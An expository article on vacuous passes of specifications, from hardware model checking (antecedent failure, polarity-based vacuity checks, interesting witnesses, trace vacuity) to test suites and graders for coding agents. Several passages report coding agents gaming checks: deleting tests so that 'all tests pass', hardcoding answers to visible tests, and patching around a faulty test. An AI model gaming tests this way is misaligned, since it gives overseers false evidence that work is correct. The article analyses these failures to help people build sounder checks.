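# Vacuous satisfaction of specifications, from model checking to coding agents

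## What it means to pass a specification vacuously

In formal verification and software testing, a system passes a specification *vacuously* when the specification holds for a reason unrelated to what its writer wanted to ensure. A specification here is any condition that someone checks a system or a piece of work against, such as a logical formula, a contract on a function, a test suite or a grading script. A vacuous pass looks like a real one because the checker reports the same result for both.

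Suppose a designer checks a chip that serves requests from other components against the rule "an acknowledgement follows every request", and the verification tool reports success. But the designer had tied the request line to zero while setting up the check, so no request ever arrives, and the tool would have reported success even for a chip with no acknowledgement circuit. Similarly, suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to work on a broken project until all tests pass. The agent deletes the tests, as researchers have caught real agents doing, and "all tests pass" is then true because no tests remain.

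Neither verdict is a logical mistake. The chip rule is a conditional, and in classical logic "if A then B" is false in exactly one case, when A is true and B is false. If A never happens, the conditional is true whatever B may be. "All tests pass" is a universal statement, and only a counterexample can make it false, here a test that fails. With no tests there is no counterexample. Each form converts into the other, since "every member of S has property P" means

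$$\forall x\,(x \in S \rightarrow P(x)),$$

and when S is empty the "if" part is false for every x.

Logic and programming both rely on this convention, odd as it looks. "Every whole number divisible by 4 is even" is a claim about all whole numbers, so it has to hold for 7, which is not divisible by 4. In programming, checking a list should give the same result as splitting it into two parts, checking each, and requiring both to pass. If one part is empty, this works only if the empty part passes. Python's built-in `all()` accordingly returns `True` for an empty list. The convention also means that in a project with no tests, "every test passes" and "every test fails" are both true. In traditional Aristotelian logic they could not both be true, because "all As are B" implied that some A exists. Modern logic dropped that implication, so anyone who cares whether the As exist has to add an *existence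 obligation*, a separate requirement that the object to be checked be present before anything is asserted about it.

### Model checking and its operators

Vacuous passes first drew systematic attention in model checking, a verification technique that dates from the early 1980s. As Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe in *Model Checking*, the engineer supplies a finite-state model of the design and a formula in temporal logic, a logic with operators for change over time. The model consists of a set of states, a relation that fixes which state can follow which, and a list of the basic facts true in each state, such as "the request line is high". The tool then searches the state space exhaustively to check whether the model satisfies the formula. Model checking is automatic and covers every execution of the model, whereas testing tries only some inputs, and older program verification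 required people to construct proofs by hand, which scaled badly. However, the model can get very large, because n components with m states each may have mⁿ combined states.

If the formula is false, most model checkers produce a counterexample, an execution that violates the formula and that the engineer can step through. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use the technique for this feature alone. If the formula is true, the user ordinarily gets only a positive answer. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* that the model checker alone gives no information about *why* a property holds, so a bare positive answer can mislead.

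The formulas in later sections use a handful of operators. A *path* is one infinite run through the model.

| Operator | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | next | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |
| A | on all paths | what follows holds on every path from the current state |
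| E | on some path | what follows holds on at least one path from the current state |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses the first four and requires the formula to hold on every path of the model. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts an A or an E in front of each of them. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, write the chip's rule in CTL as

$$AG(\text{req} \Rightarrow AF\,\text{ack}).$$

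The CTL formula AG(req → AF ack) requires that in every reachable state, if a request is present, an acknowledgement eventually comes on all paths from that state. In LTL the same rule is G(req → F ack). When `req` is false in every reachable state, the conditional is true in all of them, whatever the value of AF ack. Gurfinkel and Chechik add that the requests are controlled by the chip's environment. If the environment sends none, any chip connected to it satisfies the formula, so the result gives no information about the chip being checked.

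### Tests and graders as specifications

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the results until it stops or a program ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms for evaluating such agents. A *task* is one job with defined success criteria, and a *grader* is the logic that scores the work, which may contain several assertions. The *outcome* is the final state of the environment, not what the agent wrote along the way. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Some graders are ordinary code, such as unit tests, static analysis (tools that inspect source code without running it) and checks on the state of a database or a log. Others are language models that apply a written rubric.

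All of these are specifications in the same sense as the temporal formula. For tests the correspondence is easy to write down. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, define a test suite T as a finite set of pairs (x, o), where x is an input and o is an oracle, meaning whatever decides if the output is right. A program P is accepted when it passes every test in T:

$$acc_T(P) \iff \forall (x,o) \in T:\ o \text{ accepts } P(x).$$

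That is a universal statement over T. Let T be empty and every program satisfies it, including a blank file.

Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* reaches a similar idea from model checking. In one of its settings, a specification is itself a small program, a true-or-false function S(v, P(v)) of the input v and the output P(v). For a sorting routine, S checks that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. The paper distinguishes two reasons why part of S might play no role in testing. In *strong* vacuity, the system can never produce the behaviour which that part concerns, so adding tests won't help. *Weak* vacuity means only that the current tests passed without using that part, either because of strong vacuity or because the suite may need more tests. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the same term to hand-written checks on agents' work.

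Program verifiers also check work against a condition. A verifier tries to prove that a function meets its contract for all inputs. The contract is also a conditional: if the *precondition* holds when the function is called, the *postcondition* must hold when it returns. Rubrics are looser, but a judge that works through a list of requirements is still checking work against a condition. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes executable tests, rubrics and reward models (models trained to score outputs) together as computable approximations of what somebody wanted.

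Training often reduces the verdict to a single number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that writes the candidate program and its tests into a temporary directory and runs pytest, a common Python test runner. The reward is 1 if the run ends with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, and 0 otherwise, so the exit code is the specification for a model trained on that reward.

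The exit code a test runner returns when it finds no tests therefore matters a good deal, and test runner developers have not agreed on one. Python's standard runner, unittest, used to exit with 0 in this case. In *Unittest*, a thread on the Python developers' forum, a contributor from the Linux distribution Debian explained that when a package's tests moved to another directory between versions, the runner would find none of them and the build would succeed. The contributor proposed a failing exit code, and Python 3.12 introduced one. Runs in which every test was deliberately skipped then failed too, and participants in the thread came to agree that a skipped test differs from a missing one. According to Python's documentation, unittest now uses exit code 5 only for runs in which no tests "were run or skipped". pytest's *Exit codes* lists the same code for a run that collected no tests.

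JavaScript test tools have faced the opposite pressure, to let runs with no tests pass. *Fix Cypress CI failures caused by no spec files found* (Shehane, 2026) describes builds that broke only because the Cypress test tool found no test files, and presents a new option that lets such runs pass. Jest, another JavaScript test runner, has a similar option. Passing and failing an empty run are both reasonable, because developers sometimes expect an empty suite and the runner cannot detect when they do.

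The textbook's reward function uses pytest, so it gives no reward for an empty test file. With unittest from before Python 3.12, it would have given full reward. Pytest offers little protection, though, because adding a single test with an empty body makes it exit with code 0.

### Three sources of a vacuous pass

One of Anthropic's illustrative tasks shows the different ways this can happen. An agent has to repair a login page that lets people in when the password field is empty. Suppose the grader enforces three rules: the server rejects every login attempt with an empty password, the static analyser reports no warning in any file of the login module, and the security log contains a blocked attempt.

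*The trigger never occurs.* The rule that the server must reject empty passwords holds if nobody submits one during the check, or if the agent has broken the server so that no login attempt reaches it. The chip example is also of this kind. Gurfinkel and Chechik trace the older name for this case, *antecedent failure*, to Beatty and Bryant, who used it in 1994.

*The checked set is empty.* An agent that deletes the login module leaves no file for the analyser to warn about. The deleted test suite is another example.

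*The clause does no work.* Suppose the log already holds a blocked attempt from an earlier run. The log rule was then true before the agent started, and it stays true whatever the agent does, short of erasing the log. Some clauses are idle in every system, because of how their author wrote them. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) has a small example about a vehicle, where F carries a time window in seconds:

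$$F_{[0,10]}\big((speed > 100) \lor F_{[0,10]}(speed > 80)\big).$$

Any vehicle that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80 at that moment, so the right half of the "or" is true whenever the left half is. Deleting "speed > 100" therefore changes no vehicle's verdict. A pass still establishes that the vehicle exceeded 80 at some point, but an engineer who sees 100 in a verified requirement may well wrongly assume that the pass establishes something about that speed too.

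These cases overlap logically. An empty set is a trigger ("x is a member of S") that never occurs, and when the chip receives no requests, the clause AF ack has no effect on the verdict. The overlap lets the formal definition in the next section cover all the cases with one criterion, which is whether some part of the formula could change without changing the verdict. Separating them is still useful because they need different repairs. If a trigger never occurs, the repair is to supply an execution in which it does. If a set is empty, the repair is to require that it have a member, and if a clause has no effect, the repair is to rewrite the formula.

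### Passes that are wrong but not vacuous

Suppose a function should decide whether a number is prime, and its test suite checks only 2, 9 and 17. An agent that has seen the tests writes a function that returns "yes" for 2 and 17 and "no" for everything else. All three tests pass, but the function is useless because it gives the wrong answer for every prime except 2 and 17, including 3.

Yet the suite does not pass vacuously, because every test ran and compared a real output with an expected one. The suite would fail if 17 were removed from the function's list, or if the expected answer for 9 were changed. The verdict therefore depends on the program, but only on its behaviour at three points. Sion and April note that the set of programs that pass the visible tests is far larger than the set that meets the specification behind them, because the tests sample a small part of the possible inputs.

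*Specification gaming* means satisfying the wording of a check while missing its purpose. Gaming and vacuity can occur together or separately. Debian's builds passed vacuously without anyone gaming the check, while an agent that deletes the tests does both. The prime-number function is gaming without vacuity, and so is a case in *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), where the test was at fault. An automatically generated test typed a value into a web page before the page's framework was ready to receive it, and the input was lost. The agent made the test pass by adding its own listener, which bypassed the framework's event handling. The test ran, the value arrived and the assertion held, but the listener was needed only because the test typed faster than any real user does.

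New inputs immediately expose the prime-number function, which is the reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent. But new inputs do little to fix vacuity. Adding a thousand tests doesn't help if the agent can delete the directory that contains them, and neither does simulating the chip for longer while its request line is tied to zero.

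## A hardware rule whose trigger never occurs

The term *antecedent failure* comes from processor verification. Beatty and Bryant (1994), in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, checked a 16-bit processor whose circuit they had extracted from the fabricated layout. Formal verification of a microprocessor had previously required an automatic theorem prover, but their method needed little more than a symbolic simulator, which runs the circuit on variables instead of particular zeros and ones. A single run therefore covers every value the variables can take.

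A typical statement about a processor has the form "if the processor starts in a certain state and receives a certain instruction, then some steps later its registers hold certain values." The "if" part is the *antecedent*. An engineer can easily write an antecedent that no run of the circuit satisfies, for instance by requiring a 1 on a wire that the circuit always holds at 0. The statement then passes vacuously, and a mistake in the logic for that instruction goes unnoticed.

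Three years later, a group at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa presented a way for a model checker to detect such passes automatically. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2001) gives a fuller version of the method, which IBM used in its model checker RuleBase. The group reported that typically about 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. When a formula held non-trivially, the tool could produce an example execution, and reading these examples exposed a problem in about 10% of cases.

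Suppose a new design has a hundred formulas and all of them pass. About twenty of those passes would be vacuous. Of the other eighty, about eight would conceal a problem that an engineer could find by reading an example. Both percentages are round numbers from one laboratory's experience, so they may not apply to other teams or tools. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite the 20% figure, together with a 2002 case study by Purandare and Somenzi, as a reason so many researchers took up the subject.

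A rate as high as one in five is less surprising given how engineers set up a first run. They usually verify each block of a chip separately. To supply the block's inputs, the engineer writes an *environment*, a small model of the block's surroundings that is meant to produce only inputs the block could receive in use. If the environment is too permissive, the model checker reports failures that could never happen on the real chip, so the engineer restricts the inputs further. If these restrictions go too far, the environment stops sending requests to the block.

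The environment is only one possible cause. The specification might name the wrong signal, or treat a signal as active when high although it was designed to be active when low. The design might also have a bug that stops it from reaching the state in which the trigger occurs, and then the vacuous pass is the only sign of a real fault in the chip. Simmonds and colleagues class vacuity detection as a check for errors in the property, and list other techniques for errors in the model and the environment. In IBM's experience, however, vacuity detection led engineers to errors in all three.

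### Why searching for the trigger is not enough

A tool can check each rule of the form "if A then B" for antecedent failure by searching for an execution in which A occurs. Beer and colleagues gave examples of vacuous passes that this search misses.

To begin with, an engineer can write the same rule without an "if". The formula

$$AG(\neg request \lor AX\,ack)$$

requires that in every reachable state, either there is no request or every possible next state has an acknowledgement. It is logically equivalent to AG(request → AX ack) and passes vacuously on exactly the same chips, but it has no antecedent to search for. A tool could turn the "or" back into a conditional, but it would have to guess which way round. "If some next state lacks an acknowledgement, there is no request now" is also equivalent, and its antecedent is a missing acknowledgement.

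Conditionals can also sit inside one another, as in

$$AG(p \rightarrow AX(q \rightarrow AX\,r)).$$

Let p be a request for a shared bus, q the grant of the bus and r the arrival of data. The formula requires that whenever a grant comes one step after a request, data arrives one step after the grant. Suppose the bus controller always takes at least two steps to grant a request. Requests and grants both occur in the model, so a search for the outer trigger p succeeds, and so does a search for q. But no grant comes exactly one step after a request, so the model checker never has to check whether data arrives.

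The remaining example involves the "until" operator. Take the rule that after a request, a block keeps its busy signal on until it is done:

$$AG(request \rightarrow A[busy\ U\ done]).$$

The formula p U q holds immediately if q is already true, because there are then no earlier steps at which p has to hold. If the designer forgot to reset the done signal after the previous job, the signal is still on when the next request arrives. The until clause is then satisfied immediately, so the block could leave out the busy signal altogether and still pass. In this case, both the trigger and the event that the rule waits for occur.

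### When a part affects the verdict

One definition by Beer and colleagues covers all these passes. Let M be a model, φ a formula and ψ a part of φ, and let φ[ψ ← x] be φ with ψ replaced by x.

- The part ψ *affects* φ in M if there is some formula x for which φ and φ[ψ ← x] have different truth values in M.
- The formula φ is *vacuous* in M if at least one of its parts does not affect it in M.

Under this definition, a formula is vacuous relative to a particular model. AG(request → AX ack) can stop being vacuous on a chip after someone repairs the environment. The definition does not depend on triggers or conditionals, so it also covers the disjunction, the nested rule and the until rule. In the until example, busy does not affect the formula, since replacing it with any other condition would give the same verdict.

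The definition cannot be applied directly, because showing that a part does *not* affect a formula would require trying every possible replacement x, and there are infinitely many. But Beer and colleagues proved that for a formula that holds, checking a single well-chosen replacement is enough.

### Polarity and the replacement theorem

The choice depends on the *polarity* of the part. A part has positive polarity if making it easier to satisfy can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if doing so can only make the whole formula harder to satisfy. Gurfinkel and Chechik define polarity by counting the negations around the part. An even number gives positive polarity and an odd number gives negative. For example, p is positive in ¬EX ¬p ("no next state lacks p") and negative in ¬EX p ("no next state has p").

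A → B is short for ¬A ∨ B, so the left side of an implication is negated. In AG(request → AX ack), therefore, request has negative polarity and ack has positive polarity. The rule is easier to meet if more events count as acknowledgements, and harder if more count as requests.

The theorem concerns a formula φ that holds in M and a part ψ that occurs once in it:

- If ψ has positive polarity, it affects φ in M exactly when φ[ψ ← false] fails in M.
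- If ψ has negative polarity, it affects φ in M exactly when φ[ψ ← true] fails in M.

In both cases, no other replacement for that part would make the formula harder to satisfy. If the strengthened formula still holds, the original part did not affect whether the formula held.

The proof rests on monotonicity. Suppose x holds in every state in which y holds, so that x is at least as easy to satisfy as y. Put each of them in the place of ψ and work outwards through the formula, one operator at a time. "And", "or", all the temporal operators and both path quantifiers preserve the order: if a part holds in more states, or on more paths, then whatever these operators build from it holds in at least as many as before. Negation reverses the order. After an even number of reversals the order is the original one, so for a part of positive polarity

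$$\varphi[\psi \leftarrow false] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow true]$$

for every formula x, because false is the hardest condition to satisfy and true is the easiest.

If φ[ψ ← false] holds in M, then by the first arrow φ[ψ ← x] holds in M for every x. Since φ also holds, no replacement changes the verdict, so ψ does not affect φ. If φ[ψ ← false] fails in M, then replacing ψ with false changes the verdict, because φ holds, so ψ does affect φ. For negative polarity, the implications are reversed, and we use true instead of false.

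In the until rule, busy is positive, so the theorem lets us test its effect by replacing it with false, which gives AG(request → A[false U done]). No step can satisfy false, so done must hold immediately, and the formula reduces to AG(request → done). The model checker finds this true in the faulty design and reports that busy has no effect. For the nested rule, replacing r with false gives a formula equivalent to AG(p → AX ¬q), which holds exactly when no q comes one step after a p. Separate searches for p and q failed to detect this combination.

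### What the check costs

The check only needs to replace the formula's minimal parts, which here are the basic facts, such as request and ack. It doesn't need to replace larger parts, such as AX ack or the whole of request → AX ack. Any change to a minimal part also changes the larger parts that contain it, so if every minimal part affects the formula, every larger part does too.

Checking for vacuity therefore takes one extra model-checking run per minimal subformula. AG(request → AX ack) needs two extra runs, and the nested rule needs three.

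Without the theorem the bill is higher. Simmonds and colleagues describe a naive procedure that replaces each part with true and then with false, and compares the two verdicts. For "all requests are eventually serviced", or G(request → F serviced), this gives four runs:

| Replacement | Resulting formula |
|---|---|
| request ← true | G(true → F serviced) |
| request ← false | G(false → F serviced) |
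| serviced ← true | G(request → F true) |
| serviced ← false | G(request → F false) |

The runs for the second and third rows are unnecessary. Their formulas hold in every model, because a conditional with a false antecedent is always true and F true always holds. The theorem selects the other two runs.

Either way, an ordinary model checker can run the altered formulas. But a single run on an industrial design can take a long time, and the number of extra runs grows with the size of the property. Simmonds and colleagues looked for a way to skip some of these runs in bounded model checking, which examines executions only up to a fixed number of steps. A bounded model checker builds one large formula of propositional logic that can be made true only if the model can violate the property within that number of steps. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true, and either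 finds a violation or proves that none exists within the bound. The proof contains information about which parts of the property mattered.

Their example has a property with six variables, a to f, which contributes five clauses to the large formula: ¬a, a ∨ b, ¬b ∨ c, d ∨ e ∨ f, and a ∨ ¬c ∨ d. The model contributes ¬b ∨ ¬c, b, ¬e, and d ∨ f. The solver proves that these clauses contradict one another in four steps. It derives b from ¬a and a ∨ b, then c from b and ¬b ∨ c, then ¬b from c and the model's clause ¬b ∨ ¬c. The fourth step derives a contradiction from ¬b and the model's clause b.

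This proof does not use the variables d, e and f. Changing them in the property would leave the proof intact, so the property is vacuous in all three, and the tool detects this without another run. The naive procedure would have needed twelve runs for six variables, but now six are enough, two each for a, b and c. The paper's more precise methods use the same proof to eliminate a and b too, because the proof still holds when a fresh, unconstrained variable replaces either one in the property. However, a solver may return a proof that uses a variable a different proof would not need. The shortcut can therefore miss vacuous parts, and a complete analysis still needs the naive runs for the remaining variables.

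### The rule on three small chips

The rule AG(request → AX ack) is simple enough to check by hand. Consider a chip with three states:

| State | request | ack | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (idle) | no | no | s₀, s₁ |
| s₁ (request arrives) | yes | no | s₂ |
| s₂ (chip answers) | no | yes | s₀ |

The chip starts in s₀ and may stay there for any length of time. In s₀ and s₂ there is no request, so the conditional is true. In s₁ there is a request, and the only possible next state, s₂, has an acknowledgement, so the conditional is true there too and the rule holds.

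If the engineer now ties the request line to zero, the chip can no longer move from s₀ to s₁, so it stays in s₀ forever. No request occurs in s₀, so the rule holds again.

The model checker has given the same answer twice, and the replacements tell the two cases apart. Since ack is positive, it becomes false:

$$AG(request \rightarrow AX\,false).$$

AX false is true in a state only if false holds in every next state. Every state in these models has at least one next state, so AX false is never true, and the conditional can hold only where there is no request. The strengthened formula is therefore equivalent to AG ¬request, "no request ever occurs". With the request line tied to zero, this formula is true, so by the theorem ack does not affect whether the rule holds, and the pass is vacuous. On the working chip the formula is false, because the chip can reach s₁.

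Because request has negative polarity, we replace it with true, which gives AG(true → AX ack), or simply AG AX ack. This formula requires an acknowledgement at every step after the first, even without a request. It fails on both chips because each can stay in s₀, where there is no acknowledgement, so request affects the original rule on both.

On the chip without requests, the check reports ack as the idle part, even though the fault lies with request, because the value of ack makes no difference there. The rule still depends on request, since it would fail if requests were present all the time. An engineer who reads the report therefore has to look for the reason the reported part has no effect. The strengthened formula is a good place to start, because it simplifies to "no request ever occurs", which is the explanation.

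A different fault shows why request is worth checking. Suppose requests arrive normally, but the acknowledgement line is stuck at 1, so ack is true in all three states. The rule holds because an acknowledgement follows every state, whether or not there was a request. A search for antecedent failure finds nothing wrong, since the chip does reach s₁. Replacing ack with false gives "no request ever occurs", which fails, so ack passes the test as well. But replacing request with true gives AG AX ack, which holds on this chip.

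| Chip | Original rule | ack ← false | request ← true | Part with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request line tied to 0 | holds | holds | fails | ack |
| Working chip | holds | fails | fails | none |
| Acknowledgement line stuck at 1 | holds | fails | holds | request |

Whether the stuck line is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Some blocks are always ready and may signal this permanently. But if the acknowledgement is supposed to confirm to another component that the chip has received its request, a signal that never changes carries no information, and checking the original rule cannot reveal this problem.

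### Interesting witnesses

When the strengthened formula fails, the model checker produces a counterexample. For AG(request → AX false) on the working chip, the counterexample is the path

$$s_0,\ s_1,\ s_2,\ s_0,\ \ldots$$

This path violates only the strengthened formula, since the original rule holds on every path of the chip. The strengthened formula amounts to "no request ever occurs", so a path that violates it must contain a request. The model checker has thus produced an execution in which a request arrives in s₁ and the chip acknowledges it in s₂. Beer and colleagues call such an execution an *interesting witness*. The run that tests for vacuity also generates the witness, without extra computation.

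The same reasoning works for any formula whose path quantifiers are all "on all paths", provided the counterexample is a single path. If such a formula φ holds in the model, it also holds on each path taken alone. So φ holds on the counterexample path and φ[ψ ← false] fails there, which by definition means that ψ affects φ on that path. If ψ has negative polarity, we replace it with true instead of false, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

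The proviso about a single path excludes formulas such as AX p ∨ AX q, which requires that either all next states have p or all next states have q. Showing that this formula fails may require two next states, one without p and one without q, and a single path passes through only one next state. Beer and colleagues therefore worked with a fragment of ACTL they called w-ACTL. ACTL is the part of CTL that uses only "on all paths" and applies negation only to basic facts. In w-ACTL, whenever an operator such as "or" or "until" joins two formulas, at least one of them must contain no temporal operators. This rules out AX p ∨ AX q and guarantees that one path is enough for a counterexample. The conditional rules typical of hardware usually meet this restriction, since a trigger like "request" is a plain fact about the current state.

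On the working chip, the path above also shows that request affects the rule. Its first step leads from s₀ to s₁, where there is no acknowledgement, so it violates AG AX ack too. However, one path may not be enough to show that every part of a formula matters. Suppose a block selects either read or write mode at start-up and stays in it for the rest of the run, and a single formula contains one rule about reads and another about writes. Both rules can affect the verdict, but no execution exercises both, so the engineer would need one witness for reading and another for writing.

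Someone has to read the witnesses, and IBM's 10% figure comes from that reading. The formulas were true and had passed the vacuity check, so no automatic test had flagged them, and an engineer told only that they had passed would have had no reason to look further. In a witness for the request rule, an engineer might notice that the acknowledgement arrives while the chip is still resetting, or that the data lines carry nonsense when it arrives. The rule doesn't mention resets or data, so neither observation contradicts it, but either one could mean that the design is faulty and that the specification lacks a rule.

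With a witness, the engineer can step through an execution after a pass as well as after a failure. The proof that the rule holds covers all executions, but the witness shows only one in which the rule is satisfied non-vacuously. Behaviour that no formula mentions remains unchecked, and engineers look for it by altering the system instead of the formula.

### Extending the check to all of CTL*

The original IBM method applied only to a limited fragment of ACTL and used a restricted notion of vacuity. Kupferman and Vardi (1999) removed both restrictions in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Their method works for CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL and lets engineers combine path quantifiers and temporal operators freely. It also requires *every* subformula to affect the formula's truth value in the system. For the request rule, this means testing request as well as ack.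 Testing request catches the chip with the stuck acknowledgement line, which testing ack alone would miss.

The replacement theorem extends easily to CTL*, because "on some path" preserves order just as "on all paths" does. Gurfinkel and Chechik explain that if a part occurs only once in a formula, one ordinary model-checking question is enough to test it for vacuity. A formula that repeats a part needs a more careful definition of vacuity.

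Witnesses are harder to extend. The formula AG EF reset requires that from every reachable state, some path leads to a reset. Replacing reset with false gives AG EF false, which fails in the initial state of every model because no path can reach a state where false holds. The test correctly shows that reset affects the rule whenever the rule holds. But the counterexample stops at the initial state and need not contain a reset, so it is useless as a demonstration. A convincing demonstration would have to show a path to a reset from each reachable state, which a single execution generally cannot do. Kupferman and Vardi therefore treated generating single-path witnesses and counterexamples for branching-time formulas as a separate problem and analysed its complexity.

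Vacuity detection has since become routine in hardware verification. Chockler, Guha and Kupferman describe it in *Timed vacuity* as a leading sanity check for specifications that pass, and report that most industrial model-checking tools include it. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not treat every vacuous pass as a problem.

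## Vacuous passes that engineers ignore, and stricter definitions

IBM's original check replaced only one part of each formula. Testing more parts can find more mistakes, but it can also produce more reports that the engineer does not care about. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, compared the two approaches. They ran their own tool, which replaced every basic fact in each formula, on 588 CTL formulas for 88 models. They ran IBM's method on the 411 of those formulas in w-ACTL, the fragment it could handle.

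| | Replacing every basic fact | IBM's method |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas checked | 588 | 411 |
| Formulas that passed vacuously | 100 | 34 |
| Models with a vacuous pass | 35 | 8 |

Of the 588 formulas, 470 held, and about 21% of those passes were vacuous. That is close to IBM's one in five, but the figures are not really comparable. IBM's came from first runs on new hardware, whereas this collection included a tic-tac-toe game and a vending machine, and IBM's own method flagged only 8% of the formulas it could handle.

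The most useful case was a floating-point multiplier with the rule

$$AG(START \land valid(x) \land valid(y) \rightarrow valid(z)).$$

One rule for the multiplier requires the output z to be valid if an operation starts with valid inputs x and y. Valid numbers exclude certain very small ones that the multiplier does not support. IBM's method found nothing wrong with the multiplier, because the triggers of its rules do occur. Replacing each basic fact separately gave 24 altered versions of this rule, and 20 of them held. Purandare and Somenzi read those 20 and found that the environment never assigned a value to one of the inputs, and that an overflow could corrupt the highest bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so the rule didn't need its condition.

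Another case, the dining philosophers problem, produced what they called noise. In this standard exercise about shared resources, neighbours at a round table share chopsticks, and two neighbours must never hold the same one at the same time. The rule described a philosopher with the right chopstick as holding "only the right one, or both". The model stored each chopstick as a separate bit, so "holds the right one" would have been enough. The tool correctly reported the extra detail as vacuous, but the shorter rule means the same thing, so the engineer gains nothing by rewriting the original.

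Purandare and Somenzi considered such reports an acceptable drawback, partly because the whole check took about as long as ordinary model checking in most cases. They evaluated the original formula and all its altered versions in a single pass. A strengthened formula can hold only in states where the original holds, so the answer for one narrows the search for the other.

### Parts that occur more than once

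Purandare and Somenzi treated each occurrence of a signal as a separate part. This keeps the replacement theorem usable, because a single occurrence normally has one polarity. But a signal that occurs twice can have negative polarity in one place and positive polarity in the other, as in

$$G(alarm \rightarrow X\,alarm),$$

which requires an alarm to stay on once it has come on. If the alarm is on at more steps, the "if" part applies more often, which makes the rule harder to satisfy, but the "then" part also holds more often, which makes it easier. So neither true nor false is the hardest replacement. If we replace both occurrences with true, we get G(true → X true), which holds in every system. If we replace both with false, we get G(false → X false), which also holds in every system. A tool that tried only these two constants would conclude that the alarm never matters to a rule that is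 about nothing else.

Testing one occurrence at a time has the opposite weakness. G(alarm → alarm) is true whatever the alarm does, so it should count as vacuous. Suppose the alarm is off for a few steps, then comes on and stays on. Replacing the left occurrence with true gives "the alarm is always on", and replacing the right one with false gives "the alarm is never on". Both fail, so both occurrences appear to matter and the test does not detect the vacuity.

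Engineers at Intel encountered mixed polarity even in formulas that didn't repeat a signal. Their specification language, ForSpec, has an "exclusive or" operator, and p ⊕ q is short for (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q), in which p has both polarities. In 2003 Armoni, Fix, Flaisher and colleagues proposed a definition that handles such cases, and Flaisher's thesis, *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, develops it in full.

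They replace every occurrence of the part ψ with a new variable x that has no connection to the system. Along each path, x may be true or false at each step, in any pattern. The part ψ does not affect φ in M if

$$M \models \forall x.\ \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x],$$

that is, if the altered formula holds on every path of M for every possible sequence of values of x. They call this *trace vacuity*, because x varies along a trace, meaning a single path.

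For the latching alarm, the sequence "true, false, …" violates G(x → X x) at the first step, so the alarm matters. No sequence can violate G(x → x), so there the alarm does not matter. On the system whose alarm comes on after a few steps, the three tests give these verdicts:

| Replacement | G(alarm → alarm) | G(alarm → X alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence at a time, by the harder constant | not vacuous | not vacuous |
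| Both occurrences, by true and then by false | vacuous | vacuous |
| Both occurrences, by every sequence of values | vacuous | not vacuous |

Only the last row is right for both formulas. Flaisher still recommends running the occurrence check, because a signal can matter to a rule overall even when one of its occurrences is unnecessary.

An ordinary model checker can cover all of the infinitely many sequences in one check. The tool adds x to the model as a free input that can take either value at each step, then checks φ[ψ ← x]. The extra variable at most doubles the number of states, and for LTL the problem stays in the same complexity class as model checking.

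The check becomes much harder to compute for regular expressions, which languages such as ForSpec use to describe patterns of events. One of Flaisher's examples requires a grant one cycle after the pattern "a request, then any number of cycles without an acknowledgement, then an acknowledgement". If the part after the request could be replaced with any pattern and the rule would still hold, the chip must be ignoring acknowledgements and granting everything from the moment of the request. Testing this means varying a set of *intervals*, each with a start and an end, instead of a set of single steps. The best known method needs exponentially more memory than model checking in the worst case, and a lower bound suggests that an exponential overhead is unavoidable. For practical use, Flaisher suggests restricting the check to regular expressions with a single polarity, which reduces it to ordinary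 model checking.

### Changes that should not matter

IBM's original definition also allowed many replacements, since x could be any temporal formula. It seems to handle the latching alarm correctly, because some other signal in the model will usually switch off after being on. But this makes the verdict depend on which other signals the model contains.

Gurfinkel and Chechik show how this goes wrong. A chip that never leaves its initial state, like the one with its request line tied to zero, has only one path, and any formula about the present and future has the same value at every step of it. Replacing the alarm with such a formula therefore cannot violate the rule, so the alarm is idle by the original definition. Adding an unrelated component with a signal q that switches on and off changes this result. Replacing the alarm with q gives G(q → X q), which fails, so the alarm is no longer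 idle.

Extending the logic can have the same effect. Suppose a system starts at step 0 in a state where p is true, then moves to a state where p is false and stays there forever. No formula about the present and future can distinguish step 1 from step 2. A formula with an operator for "at the previous step" can, because p was true just before step 1 but not just before step 2. Adding this operator to the logic can therefore turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one without changing the system or the rule.

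Gurfinkel and Chechik call a definition *robust* if irrelevant changes like these leave its verdict alone. Trace vacuity is robust for LTL, but they found that it fails for branching-time logics. Their example is

$$AG(AX\,p \lor AX\,\neg p),$$

The formula "in every state, the next value of p is already settled" holds on a chip with one state however p varies along the path, because there is only one possible next step. p therefore seems not to affect whether the formula holds. If the state is split into two identical copies, each of which can lead to either copy, the chip's behaviour does not change, and no CTL formula can distinguish the two models. But p can now vary so that it is true in one copy and false in the other, which violates the formula.

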